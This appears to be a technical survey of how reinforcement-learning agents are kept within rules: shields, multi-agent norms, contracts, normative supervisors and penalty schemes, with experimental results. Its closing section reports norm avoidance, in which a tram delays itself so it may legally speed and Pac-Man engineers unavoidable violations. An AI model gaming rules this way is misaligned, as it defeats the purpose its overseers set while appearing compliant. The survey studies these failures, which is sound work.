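Sometimes nobody knows the new bans in advance, or checking them all takes too long. In civil engineering, for example, each change to a building's design may need a long simulation to check whether it is allowed. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) studies a learner that discovers which actions are valid by trying them. Each attempt reveals an exact score, which is positive if the action is valid. An invalid action ends the episode. The score is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action, so the learner can rule out every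 set of weights that doesn't match the scores it has seen. It can then classify many actions without trying them, and makes at most d mistakes.

When the mask changes a little, the learner can reuse this knowledge by starting with masks close to the old one. In simulations with 1,000 random environments, each with ten states and five actions, this substantially reduced the reward lost while learning, but it helped less when the new mask was further from the old one. The method assumes noise-free scores. Because the learner has to attempt some invalid actions, the method suits settings where checks are resource-intensive better than settings where invalid actions are dangerous.

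### What to log

The designer should record the world state, norm state, allowed set, chosen action, executed action and reward at every step, together with the version of the norm. From these records, anyone can run the machine again and check that each ban took effect at the right time. Three summary figures are also useful:

| Figure | How to obtain it | What a high value may mean |
|---|---|---|
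| Blocked choices | share of steps on which the shield replaced the agent's choice | the agent has not learnt the norm and relies on the shield |
| Steps with one allowed action | share of steps on which the agent had no choice | the norm makes most of the decisions |
| Reward lost | difference in average return between the norm and an alternative, measured in a simulator | the norm is stricter than necessary |

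Krasowski and colleagues track blocked choices as an "intervention rate" and report that a low rate often coincided with a high reward. At the crossing, an agent trained with the naive option chooses "go" on about half the steps in q₂, so the shield blocks about 25 per cent of all its choices. With a penalty and 10 per cent random exploration, the rate falls to about 2.5 per cent. A sudden rise in the rate after training may mean the environment has changed or a sensor is faulty.

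Pre-shielding leaves no blocked choices to count. A designer could instead log the probability the network gives to banned actions before masking, but masked training does not correct these probabilities, so they may not be informative.

Agent 1 has only one allowed action on half its steps under the traffic light, as the designer intended. If that share of steps approached 100 per cent, the agent would have almost nothing to learn. A rising share can also be an early sign that the agent is drifting into situations where only one safe action remains.

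Whether the traffic light reduces agent 1's reward depends on the comparison. Compared with no norm, it raises agent 1's best return from 0 to about 5.3. If the norm instead permanently banned "go" for agent 2, agent 1 could cross at every step and earn 10. Compared with that ban, agent 1 gives up about 4.7 under the traffic light so that agent 2 can cross too.

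## Several learners under one norm

When both agents at the crossing learn, each one's environment includes another agent whose behaviour keeps changing. The convergence argument for a single learner no longer applies, because it assumes fixed probabilities. As ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) note in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, learning with several agents has no general convergence guarantee, with or without a shield. Safety guarantees that cover every run still hold.

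### Why separate shields fail

Suppose each agent at the crossing has its own shield, and the designer computes the two shields separately. If the designer makes each shield safe against anything the other agent might do, as in a safety game for one learner, neither agent ever crosses. If the designer instead assumes for each shield that the other agent will wait, both shields allow "go" and the agents can crash. Whether "go" is safe for one agent depends on what the other does at the same step, so the designer has to work out both agents' restrictions together.

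### Banning combinations or banning actions

A shield over joint actions can ban only the pair (go, go). The traffic light has to ban more:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Joint shield | Traffic light in q₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| go | go | banned | banned |
| go | noop | allowed | allowed |
| noop | go | allowed | banned |
| noop | noop | allowed | allowed |

A Mealy-machine norm cannot express "not both". It bans actions agent by agent, so the joint actions that remain are all the combinations of the agents' allowed sets, which *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* writes as a product:

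Avl(1) × Avl(2) × … × Avl(N)

If "go" is in both agents' sets, the product of those sets includes (go, go). The norm therefore has to ban "go" for one agent, which leaves two combinations, while a joint shield would leave three. The gap widens with more agents: if five share a junction that only one may enter at a time, a joint shield leaves six of the 32 combinations and a norm still leaves two.

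In return, the norm lets each agent choose independently. In q₁, agent 1 can go without knowing what agent 2 is choosing. Under the joint shield, agent 1 may go only if agent 2 waits, so the shield has to collect both choices before either agent acts. A norm's only input is the world state, so it doesn't need the agents' choices to update its memory either. Each agent can therefore run its own copy of the machine, provided all copies start in the same state, receive the same inputs and update at the same time.

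This independence leaves some turns unused. If agent 2 never moves, agent 1 can cross at every step under the joint shield, but only at every second step under the traffic light. A norm can avoid some of this waste if the world state shows which agents are waiting to cross, as road sensors do for real traffic lights.

### One central shield

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extend the safety game to several agents by letting one player choose all the agents' actions. The resulting shield is a Mealy machine that reads the agents' chosen actions as well as an observation of the world, and outputs the joint action to carry out. It leaves safe joint actions unchanged. If a joint action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one, changing as few agents' choices as possible, and penalises the agents whose choices it changed.

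When both agents choose "go" at the crossing, stopping either one makes the joint action safe, so this rule does not determine which one to stop. If the shield always stops agent 2 and agent 1 always goes, agent 2 never crosses. The shield needs memory or a random choice to divide the stops between them.

Each agent must also send its choice to the shield and wait for an answer at every step. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested the shield with two agents on four grid maps, using a learning method in which agents take account of each other only where they conflict. The table shows averages after 1,000 training episodes and includes a version that splits the shield by region.

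| Map | Collisions, no shield | Steps to target, no shield | Steps, central shield | Steps, regional shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions, but the computation needed for a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions, and four have 625. On these maps, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents.

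### Splitting the shield by region

Agents that are far apart cannot collide at the next step, so a single shield does not have to monitor all of them. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore divide the map into regions with one shield each. Each shield monitors whichever agents are in its region, up to a fixed number.

To cross between regions, an agent needs permission from the shield of the region it leaves and the shield of the region it enters. Suppose six squares in a row form two regions, squares 1 to 3 and 4 to 6. One agent stays in square 3, and another tries to move there from square 4. The first region's shield blocks the move, so the second agent stays in square 4, even if the second region's shield would let it leave. The second region's shield must therefore not let a third agent into square 4 before the move is approved. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues design every shield on the assumption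 that the neighbouring shield may block a departure, and they prove that the shields together keep all agents safe.

Regional shields made it possible to train four agents in an open space. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in another. Shielded agents never collided, but they earned less reward in the second task. Agents still have to send their choices to a shield at every step, and the designers drew the regions by hand. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* replaces fixed regions with shields that split and merge as the environment's state changes.

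### Shields without communication

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turn a central shield into one shield per agent, after which the agents don't need to communicate. This requires the set of safe joint actions to be a product of the agents' individual sets of allowed actions, which the paper calls "Cartesian". It also requires that each shield's next state can be determined without knowing what the other agents did, which the paper calls "unambiguous".

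For each state of the central shield and each observation, the algorithm starts with one safe joint action and tries to add individual actions. At the crossing it might proceed like this:

1. Start with (noop, noop).
2. Try "go" for agent 1. This adds (go, noop), which is safe, so the algorithm keeps it.
3. Try "go" for agent 2. This adds (noop, go), which is safe, and (go, go), which is not, so the algorithm rejects it.

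Agent 1 now has the right of way. The result has the form of a static norm, because a central shield that only prevents crashes at the crossing needs no memory. Melcer and colleagues prove that the individual shields enforce the same safety rule as the central shield. The theorem does not guarantee that agent 2 can ever cross, so a designer who wants that guarantee must first build turn-taking into the central shield.

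The loss of freedom can be small where agents seldom meet. On the four grid maps, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 joint actions out of 25, and the individual shields allowed 22.07. Computing the central shield took about five minutes, and splitting it into individual shields took less than 30 seconds. Agents trained with either version never collided and mostly earned similar rewards. In a second task, two particles with momentum had to avoid colliding or drifting too far apart. Without a shield, agents that saw only their relative positions and started at random places broke these rules about 116 times in 100 test episodes, but they never broke them with either type of shield. Their average return was 80.5 with individual shields, 70.8 with the central shield and 33.2 without a shield.

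Unambiguity can fail when actions have uncertain effects. In an example from the paper, several agents each control a water valve and can see every valve's flow but not its position. A valve with no flow may be shut, or it may be open but dry by chance. If the shield's next state depends on the valve's position, the agents' observations don't determine that state. This problem does not arise if every agent can observe all the facts the norm depends on.

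### Promises between agents

Individual shields can also rule out useful cooperation. In the Pressure Plate task, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. A shield that accounts for anything the other two might do must keep the runner out of the doorways, because either agent could step off its plate.

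*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a contract that gives each agent one obligation, written in a fragment of LTL for safety properties. Each agent's shield can then assume that the other agents will meet their obligations. In Pressure Plate, the two holders must stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner's shield can let it through.

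A program certifies a contract by first checking that the obligations together imply the overall safety rule. It then solves a variant of the safety game, repeatedly removing every state where no product of individual allowed sets is certain to lead to a remaining state. If the initial state remains, the contract is valid. The promises may depend on one another because the program certifies them all at once. If every promise holds now and every allowed joint action preserves them all, they also hold at the next step. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses a more restrictive method that orders the agents and lets each rely only on guarantees from earlier ones.

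At the crossing, "agent 2 never goes" is a contract that leaves agent 1 free to go or wait. If both agents can see the traffic light's colour, they can use another contract, in which each promises not to go on the other's turn. A contract still allows only products, so it cannot give the agents all three safe combinations at once. The agents benefit from having several contracts to choose from. During training, they try the certified contracts for blocks of five or ten episodes and favour those that bring the most team reward.

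The agents need to communicate only between episodes, to agree on the contract and, if necessary, share their results. The safety theorem requires them to switch contracts at the start of an episode. If one agent switched early, another might rely on a promise that no agent was keeping. For the same reason, agents that replace one norm with another while running have to coordinate the change.

Adalat and colleagues ran experiments on six tasks. In five, the program examined 1,369 to 12,001 candidate contracts and certified 16 to 390. In three tasks, including Pressure Plate, no ordinary set of individual shields could enforce the chosen safety rule. In the other three, contracts raised the reward above what ordinary individual shields achieved and close to the level of a centrally controlled shielded learner. The standard versions of these tasks had only two or three controlled agents, so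 the experiments do not show how well the search works for large groups. A further theorem states that the best safe policy remains available if some certified contract permits it, but the agents may still fail to find it.

### When copies of the norm drift apart

Suppose each agent at the crossing runs its own copy of the traffic light, and agent 2's copy misses the change after step 0:

| Step | Agent 1's copy | Agent 2's copy | Who can go |
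|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | q₁ | q₁ | agent 1 |
| 1 | q₂ | q₁ | nobody |
| 2 | q₁ | q₂ | both |
| 3 | q₂ | q₁ | nobody |
| 4 | q₁ | q₂ | both |

Each agent obeys its copy of the norm, but the two agents can still crash at every second step. If both choose at random, the probability of a crash in steps 1 to 10 is about 76 per cent, the same as under half a traffic light.

This error never corrects itself, because the traffic light changes state whatever its input. The norm that limits daily support requests recovers at midnight, when every copy's count resets to zero. A designer can add a similar reset signal to any norm, so that the machine goes to one fixed state whatever state it was in. A reset is even more important for a norm that reads sensors than for the traffic light, because a single wrong reading can send one copy through different states from the others.

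Designers can detect drift in several ways:

- The agents exchange their norm states and step numbers. For the traffic light, the norm state is a single bit.
- One computer runs the norm and broadcasts its state. An agent that misses a message takes a reserved safe action until the next one arrives. The messages go only one way, whereas a central shield has to answer every choice.
- Each agent watches the others. If agent 1's copy is in q₁ and agent 2 goes, the copies disagree. This check may come too late, since the sign of the disagreement may be a crash.
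- After a run, an engineer replays each agent's logged inputs through the machine and looks for the first step at which the norm states differ.

Two agents that compare norm states only every four steps can hold different states for up to four steps, and on two of those steps both may be allowed to go. If they choose at random whether to go, the probability of a crash in that time is about 44 per cent. Where a crash is unacceptable, an agent should confirm the norm state before every move that could cause one.

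### When agents see different things

Sometimes each agent sees only part of the world, and the agents cannot compare norm states. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) give each agent a Mealy machine that tracks every state the global shield might be in, given what the agent has observed. The agent may take only actions that are allowed in all of those states. For example, an agent that has lost track of the traffic light tracks both q₁ and q₂, and it waits because "go" is allowed in only one of them. This method handles only uncertainty that the designer has modelled, so an agent that does not know its clock has skipped a step still acts on the wrong state.

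The designer writes the desired behaviour as a short program, and a compiler turns it into a global Mealy machine and then into the local ones. If no action is certain to be safe, a local machine outputs a symbol for "shield failure". Yang and Yoshida tested the method on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, where agents chose at random among the allowed actions. The shielded rows give results for the least restrictive shield.

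| Agents | How far each sees | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | not applicable | no | 73% | none | 27% |
| 2 | 2 squares | yes | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 2 | 0 squares | yes | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | not applicable | no | 97% | none | 3% |
| 3 | 2 squares | yes | 0% | 2% | 53% |
| 3 | 1 square | yes | 0% | 41% | 26% |

Poor sight thus leads to shield failures instead of collisions. But once a shield fails, it can no longer offer the agents a safe action, so a real system needs a fallback. A more cautious shield never failed, but it mostly made agents stay still, and only about 5 per cent of the runs with two agents succeeded. Yang and Yoshida also show that two agents that see nothing can reach their targets if the designer writes a fixed timetable of safe positions. The traffic light also follows a fixed timetable, whatever happens.

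It also matters which agent has to adapt. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) describes two agents that must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart. Fixing agent 2's action works because agent 1 can adapt to the state, whereas agent 2 wouldn't know which action to choose if agent 1's were fixed. When bans depend on a fact that only some agents can observe, the norm should apply them to those agents.

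For larger problems, the 2024 method lists the possible products of allowed sets in each state. It then uses a SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula, to pick one product per state so that every agent always has an action. Finding such shields is undecidable in general, so the method sometimes fails even though a shield exists.

Memory helps here too. In one test, agents on a 6 × 6 grid saw only adjacent squares and had to move at every step. Each had a flashlight that revealed the other agent for one step and then had to recharge. With a recharge time of five steps, the average return was −20.6 for individual shields without memory, 56.0 for individual shields that remembered one step, and 81.6 for a central shield. On a 10 × 10 grid with a recharge time of two steps, however, the individual shields with memory scored 57.2 and the central shield 16.9. Melcer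 and colleagues suggest that individual shields may do well because they always treat the same observation the same way, whereas a central shield may block an action because of something the agent cannot see, which makes the environment look inconsistent to the learner.

### Agents outside the norm

A norm can exempt some agents, as in Alechina and colleagues' example of small children, who do not have to wear face masks. An exempt agent does not weaken the guarantee, because the designer's model already includes its freedom. An outsider, such as a visiting car without the shield, is an agent that the norm is supposed to restrict but nothing stops. The 2024 method of Melcer and colleagues and the theorems about norms both assume that all agents follow the protocol.

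If agent 2 is an outsider at the crossing, it can go in q₁, when agent 1 may go too. The traffic light then no longer prevents crashes. What survives depends on which group the outsider belongs to in the objective, because extra freedom can only help the outsider's own group and hurt its opponents:

| Objective, with no quantifiers inside ψ | Outsider in group A | Outsider not in group A |
|---|---|---|
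| Permission ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ | still true | may fail |
| Prohibition ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ | may fail | still true |

The shield objective ¬⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩F crash refers to every agent, so it may fail if some agents do not obey the norm. It can still hold for some events. For example, if two cars obey the light and a pedestrian does not, the cars cannot hit each other, but one may hit the pedestrian.

To restore a guarantee, the designer can synthesise the norm again with outsiders exempt, so that it cannot ban their actions. If such a norm exists, it works whatever the outsiders do, within the limits of the model. At the crossing, the only safe norm of this kind permanently bans "go" for agent 1. To let agent 1 cross safely, the designer then needs a physical barrier, or a sensor and a model that establish when the other road will stay clear.

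Agents that the shields cannot control are less of a problem if the other agents have time to react. In one of Adalat and colleagues' tasks, two controlled cars follow a lead car that the shields cannot control. The gap between neighbouring cars starts at 10 and must stay above 0 and below 20. The model includes everything the lead car might do, so the followers can keep enough distance to respond. The program certified 22 of 12,001 candidate contracts.

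### Choosing a design

1. List the agents whose actions the system can actually block. Model all the others as exempt, and check that a safe norm or shield still exists and leaves the task possible.
2. Find out whether safety depends on combinations of actions. If every safe set of joint actions is already a product, individual shields lose no freedom, provided each agent can track its shield's state.
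3. If every agent can send its choice and get an answer before acting, use a central shield for two agents. For more agents that interact only locally, use regional shields.
4. If there is no time for an answer but all agents see the same relevant facts, use a norm or decentralised shields. Choose a norm if each agent must get a turn. If a one-way broadcast is possible, send the norm state to all agents instead of relying on separate copies.
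5. If individual shields would block necessary cooperation and the agents can communicate between episodes, try contracts.
6. If agents see different things and cannot communicate, use local shields with memory. Measure how often they fail in simulation, and provide a fallback for each failure.
7. If there is neither a model nor a safety rule, but the agents cooperate and can observe everything, consider the method in Melcer, Amato and Tripakis's *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The theorems about shields computed from a known model do not cover it.

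## Norms that a shield cannot enforce, and the use of penalties instead

A shield works only if the agent always has a way to obey, which many ordinary rules do not guarantee. Two rules may require opposite things, and a rule may specify what to do after someone breaks another. Regimentation, as with a shield, makes violations impossible, so rules about what to do after a violation never apply. They can apply under enforcement, where the agent can break a rule and the designer subtracts a penalty from its reward.

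### Where regimentation breaks down

Suppose a driverless car must not cross a solid line and must not block the road, and a fallen tree lies in its lane. Driving round the tree breaks one rule and stopping breaks the other. Solving the safety game removes this state as losing, along with every state that may lead to it. If trees can fall anywhere, every state is removed and no shield exists. A safety game treats all violations alike, so it cannot consider which rule matters more, as a human driver would.

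The designer can settle the conflict in advance by changing the first rule to "do not cross the line unless something blocks the lane". A Mealy machine can easily express this exception because its output function can omit the ban whenever "blocked" is true. The exception must be in the same machine as the ban, because another norm can only add bans.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), studied how far LTL can express rules of this kind. They found that writing every exception into a rule's condition is possible, though it may be tedious, and gave an algorithm for it. For every set of propositions, the algorithm uses a theorem prover to check whether a state with those propositions violates a rule, and forbids the states that do. Twenty propositions make about a million sets, but the algorithm has to check them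 only once, before training.

Their formulas describe states, so they have to express an action through the states before and after it, and that description can also fit other actions. In their example, a merchant walking through a forest may not cut down a tree if it already carries wood. The formula describes cutting as "a tree here now, wood here at the next step", which also stops the merchant from walking from a tree to a neighbouring square where wood already lies. A Mealy-machine norm avoids the problem by banning the action itself.

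### A duty that arises from a violation

In logic, a contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies only after a violation. The standard example is "you ought not to kill, but if you kill, you ought to kill gently".

Neufeld and colleagues' merchant has a milder pair of duties. It collects wood and ore and sells them at a market on the far side of the forest. Bandits attack in certain areas, and the merchant can fight, try to escape, or hand over its goods. The rules are:

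1. Do not enter a dangerous area.
2. If you are in one, hand over your goods.

The only way out of the home area leads through a dangerous area. The merchant later reaches a second dangerous area, which it can walk around. The rules therefore require the merchant to cross the first area, give up its goods there, and avoid the second.

A shield for both rules has to prevent every violation of the first, so it bans each step into danger. The merchant therefore never leaves home or meets the bandits, so the second rule never applies, and the designer could delete that rule without changing the shield. Neufeld and colleagues prove the general result that if a run must comply with every norm, a duty that arises only from a violation adds no further restriction.

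The designer could relax the requirement and accept a violation as long as the merchant then does its follow-up duty. Under mild conditions, which the paper also states, the first rule then adds nothing. The merchant may enter danger at any time, provided it pays the bandits, just as the relaxed rule about killing would permit any gentle murder.

| Requirement | Formula | Best path for the merchant |
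|---|---|---|
| Obey both rules | G ¬danger | none; it stays near home |
| Obey the second rule only | G(danger → (¬empty ∧ X empty)) | through both dangerous areas |

Here "empty" means the merchant carries nothing. Neufeld and colleagues picked the best paths by hand because the shielding software they wanted to use was still under development.

A designer who knows the map could still write a Mealy machine that produces the intended journey. It would allow the step into the first area, ban the step into the second, and ban everything except "unload" during an attack. But the designer would have to work out the solution beforehand, and the machine would only encode it. The machine would be wrong on another map, and it would not mark the first crossing as a violation.

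This difficulty is not limited to the example. LTL can describe the runs that obey a rule, but no LTL operator can mean "it is obligatory that". The negation of an obligation is a permission, which no run can violate, so every run complies with it. A run that complied with the obligation would therefore have to satisfy both the operator's formula and its negation, which is impossible.

### A supervisor that picks the least bad action

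Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, use a logic built for norms instead. In defeasible deontic logic, a rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. They place a "normative supervisor" between the agent's sensors and its trained policy. At each step it works as follows:

1. It translates the current state and the list of possible actions into logical facts.
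2. A theorem prover derives which actions are obligatory or forbidden.
3. The supervisor removes the actions that break a rule, and the policy chooses the best of the rest.
4. If nothing is left, the supervisor scores every possible action and offers the policy those with the highest score.

To score an action, the supervisor assumes that the action is obligatory and runs the prover again:

score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

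The assumption defeats every rule that forbids the action, so breaking two rules usually scores worse than breaking one. The score counts rules without weighting them by severity, so one grave violation can score better than two trivial ones. A designer who splits a rule in two may also accidentally double its influence.

The supervisor was tested on Pac-Man in a maze with 97 food pellets and two ghosts. When Pac-Man eats a power pellet, he can eat the ghosts for a while, earning 200 points for each. The norms restrict eating ghosts. The table gives averages over 1,000 games for an agent that had learnt, without any norms, to hunt ghosts.

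| Norms | Games won | Score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Eat no ghosts and no power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and stay out of the regions around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The few ghosts eaten in the second row come from positions where every action might break the rule. Neufeld and colleagues prove that this happens only when Pac-Man is in a passage between two edible ghosts or in a dead end with an edible ghost at the entrance. Even if Pac-Man stands still, he may eat a ghost that moves onto his square.

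Solving a safety game would detect such traps in advance. The supervisor checks only the next action, and the policy was trained without the supervisor, which helps to explain the results in the fourth row, where winning was still possible. When the supervisor blocks the way to a power pellet, the policy's next-ranked action may be to stop, and Pac-Man then stays there until something changes or a ghost arrives. In the last row, some of the food lay inside the forbidden regions, so no agent could win without breaking the norms.

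The supervisor can handle a duty that applies when another rule is broken. Neufeld and colleagues added the rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so standing still. They tested this rule on a recorded position where no action complied. The supervisor recommended only "stop", because moving would have broken two rules. It also recorded the violation, which a designer can study later. The prover needed about 1 millisecond per decision, or about 46 milliseconds when no action complied.

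A supervisor that looks only one step ahead can let one violation lead to another. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Adam and Eiter, presents a program that plans further ahead. When a norm violation occurs, the program makes an emergency plan that rules out further violations within a chosen number of steps or, if that is impossible, minimizes the penalties for them. It uses answer set programming, in which the programmer states conditions and a solver searches for solutions that meet them. The agent keeps operating without retraining, which is useful if the norm was introduced after the agent was trained. But the planner needs an abstract model of the environment, as a shield does.

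### Penalties instead of bans

A penalty gives the learner itself a reason to look ahead. In 2019, De Giacomo and colleagues introduced a technique of this kind, the restraining bolt, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. Their version gives the agent extra reward for satisfying LTL formulas over finite runs.

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) shows that bonuses work badly for conditional rules. An agent complies with "do not cut trees" at every step when it is nowhere near a tree, so it can earn bonuses by dawdling. In the paper's example, the merchant gets 50 points for extracting wood or ore and 100 for each item it sells, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Let r be the bonus for each compliant step. The merchant leaves the tree alone only if r is above 50 + 100γ⁶, or about 103. But if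 r is above 60, it does better to stay among the bandits and collect bonuses until its injuries end the run, so no value of r gives the right behaviour.

Their normative restraining bolt pays nothing for compliance and charges for violations. Each norm gets a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks it:

| Duty | Violation formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α whenever β | F(β ∧ ¬α) | hand over the goods whenever bandits attack |
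| After β, keep α true until δ | F(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | after the alarm, stay indoors until the all-clear |
| After β, make α true before δ | F(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | after leaving home, reach the market before sunset |

A program turns each formula into a finite automaton that reads the current propositions and the agent's action. When automaton i detects a violation, the learner loses rᵢ points, so its reward for the step is

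R′ = R(s, a) − Σ rᵢ, summed over the norms it violates at that step

Like a Mealy-machine norm, the automaton tracks the relevant history, but it outputs a penalty instead of a set of banned actions. The agent again learns on a product state, which now combines the world state with the states of all the automata.

After a violation, the automaton returns to its initial state or, for a duty to keep something true, to its state just before the violation. Without this reset, the formula would stay true after the first violation, and the merchant would keep being penalized whatever it did. It would then have no reason to avoid the second dangerous area.

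Neufeld and colleagues set the merchant's penalties at 5 for entering danger and 120 for not handing over its goods during an attack. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant took the intended route. It crossed the first dangerous area, gave up its goods, and walked round the second, although the dangerous route offered more resources. The penalties are separate, so the duty to hand over goods still counts after the merchant has broken the norm against entering danger. A reward that cancels the penalty creates an exception. Cutting a tree carries a penalty of 100 points, but cutting one while carrying no wood also earns 100, so the merchant cut exactly one tree.

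### Computing the penalties

Neufeld and colleagues chose these penalties by trial and error. If a penalty is too small, the agent breaks the norm and accepts the penalty. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan compute the penalties from a ranking of the norms.

For every policy π, let Cᵢ(π) be the expected number of times the agent violates norm i, with later violations discounted by γ like later rewards. An ordered bolt first keeps the policies with the lowest C for the most important norm. Among those it keeps the ones with the lowest C for the next norm, and so on down the ranking. The agent's own task comes last. A linear program then looks for the smallest penalties under which the chosen policy π* beats every rival π:

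minimise r₁ + … + r_N, subject to U(π*) ≥ U(π) + ε, where U(π) = V(π) − Σ rᵢCᵢ(π)

Here V(π) is the expected return from the task itself, and ε is a small positive number. The rivals are all the other policies that would be best under some choice of penalties.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy which respects the ranking always exists, and that with the computed penalties every optimal policy respects it. The guarantee applies to the policy at the end of learning and does not limit violations during learning. Discounting also affects what "fewest violations" means. With γ = 0.9, one violation now counts as 1, while two violations ten steps from now count as 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.7, so the two later violations would be the better outcome under the theorem.

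They tried three cases in the merchant's forest:

| Norms | Penalties | What the merchant learnt |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the market by sunset; less important, avoid danger | 15.5 and 57.5 | to cross one dangerous area to arrive in time, and avoid the other |
| Avoid danger; if attacked, hand over the goods | 2.9 and 67.7 | to cross the unavoidable area, hand over the goods, and avoid the other |
| Do not cut trees, except, from step 15, when carrying no wood | 88.1, cancelled by the exception | to leave the first tree and cut the second |

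In the first case the less important norm has the larger penalty, because a penalty has to outweigh what the agent would gain by breaking the norm. The merchant already wants to reach the market, whereas the second dangerous area lies on a more profitable route. With only the ban on danger in force, the merchant circled near home until time ran out.

The third case also shows how to change norms without starting again. The agent learns separate Q-values for each norm, so a designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero. The designer may have to rerun the linear program, but not the computationally intensive part of the calculation.

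Finding the two penalties in the first case took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory, even though the map was small. The calculation extends value iteration, which normally needs the transition probabilities, so the guarantee may require a model even though the agent learns without one.

### Searching for penalties in larger environments

A strict ranking of norms can also give absurd results where some risk is unavoidable. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. If every trip carries a tiny risk of collision and staying in the garage carries none, the car never leaves the garage.

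They replace the ranking with a score. Let fᵢ be 1 if the agent never violates norm i, falling to 0 if it does so as often as possible. A policy's score is

ζ = average return / highest possible return + Σ b^w(i) · average fᵢ

The number w(i) is the norm's rank, which is higher for more important norms, and b sets how strict the ranking is. With b = 10, a rise of one percentage point in violations of a rank-2 norm cancels out a fall of ten points in violations of a rank-1 norm. A very large b brings back the strict ranking.

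A program searches for the penalties instead of computing them. It tries penalties between 50 and 5,000, trains agents with them, scores the results, and uses the scores to pick the next penalties. Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 trials for each set of norms and averaged five policies per trial. The longest training runs took about five hours each on one processor core, which comes to roughly 2,500 core-hours for a single set of norms.

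The experiments used a smaller Pac-Man maze and two learning algorithms, PPO and a deep Q-network (DQN). One norm forbids eating ghosts. A conflicting and more important norm requires Pac-Man to eat one before its score reaches 100. A third norm, which applies after a violation, requires Pac-Man to stop for a turn once it has eaten a ghost.

| Norms | Learner | Ghosts eaten per game | Games with a missed deadline | Games won |
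|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 85% |
| Eat no ghosts | PPO | 0.005 | not applicable | 89% |
| Eat one before 100 points, otherwise none | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% |
| Eat one before 100 points, otherwise none | DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% |
| The same, and stop for a turn after eating one | PPO | 1.10 | 3% | 90% |

In the conflict, the ideal is exactly one ghost per game, and PPO came close. In the last row it also stopped when it should have, with about three failures per 1,000 games. Under the same ban on ghosts, Adam and Eiter's emergency planning had a reported average of 0.19 ghosts per game. The penalised agents did far better, but they had trained with the norm from the start, for millions of steps.

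The DQN result is odder. The agent missed its deadline in 41 per cent of games and ate a ghost in at most 9 per cent. In at least half the games, then, it neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points, so the deadline never arrived and it received no penalty. It may have stalled or lost early in those games.

Agents also had trouble learning from late penalties, such as the penalty for a missed deadline, which arrives long after the choices that caused it. Agents that saw the game as images learnt the ban on ghosts very well, but Neufeld and colleagues obtained no good policies from images for the conflicting norms.

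### Agents that arrange their own exceptions

An agent can obey every rule and still defeat a rule's purpose. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, some people adopted a dog because dog owners were allowed out for walks. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) describes the same behaviour in learning agents and calls it norm avoidance.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a driverless tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. The tram gets more reward for picking up more passengers, so it learns to wait at the stop until it is late and then speed. This violates no norm, so neither a shield nor a penalty for violations has any effect.

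The supervised Pac-Man may have shown a mild form of this. In one test, the ban on eating ghosts lapsed for the rest of the game once Pac-Man broke it. Over 1,000 games it broke the ban 55 times but ate 97 ghosts, compared with about 43 under the plain ban. Neufeld and colleagues say the extra rewards after a first violation taught the agent to get into positions where eating a ghost was unavoidable.

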